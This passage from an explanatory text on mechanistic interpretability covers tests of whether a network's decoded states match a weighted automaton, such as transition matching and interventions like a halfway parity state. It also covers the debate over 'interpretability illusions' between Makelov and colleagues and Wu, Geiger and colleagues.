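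3. **Matching transitions.** Multiplying the decoded vector by A(σ) gives the vector that one decodes after the symbol σ. If decoding is perfect, this follows automatically. If decoding is imperfect, it is a further test, and a more demanding version decodes the state once and then lets the automaton run alone for many symbols. In a recurrent network, each hidden state really does come from the previous one. A transformer can pass without any such update, because it may compute each position's vector afresh from the tokens.

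4. **Interventions with predicted effects.** The analyst changes the decoded state from v to v′ and leaves everything else alone. After every continuation s, the output should be βᵀA(s)v′. Testing several continuations is important, because a change that only alters the next output may have edited the answer and not the memory.

Interventions can also test whether a network's updates are linear, like the automaton's. In the parity machine with outputs 0 and 1, an analyst can set the state vector to (1/2, 1/2), halfway between "odd" and "even", which no string produces. Both matrices leave this vector unchanged, so the automaton's output stays at 1/2 whatever follows. A recurrent network that uses a non-linear function to correct errors would drift to one of the two states. This network and a linear one could both pass the first three tests, and only this intervention would distinguish them.

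Researchers disagree about how far to trust interventions on selected directions. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that such interventions can create "interpretability illusions". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) answered that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most people would accept. They attributed the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their maps. Whichever side is right, testing a map on new kinds of input is a useful safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues fitted flexible maps on one set of names and tested them on another, the maps no longer matched the algorithm.
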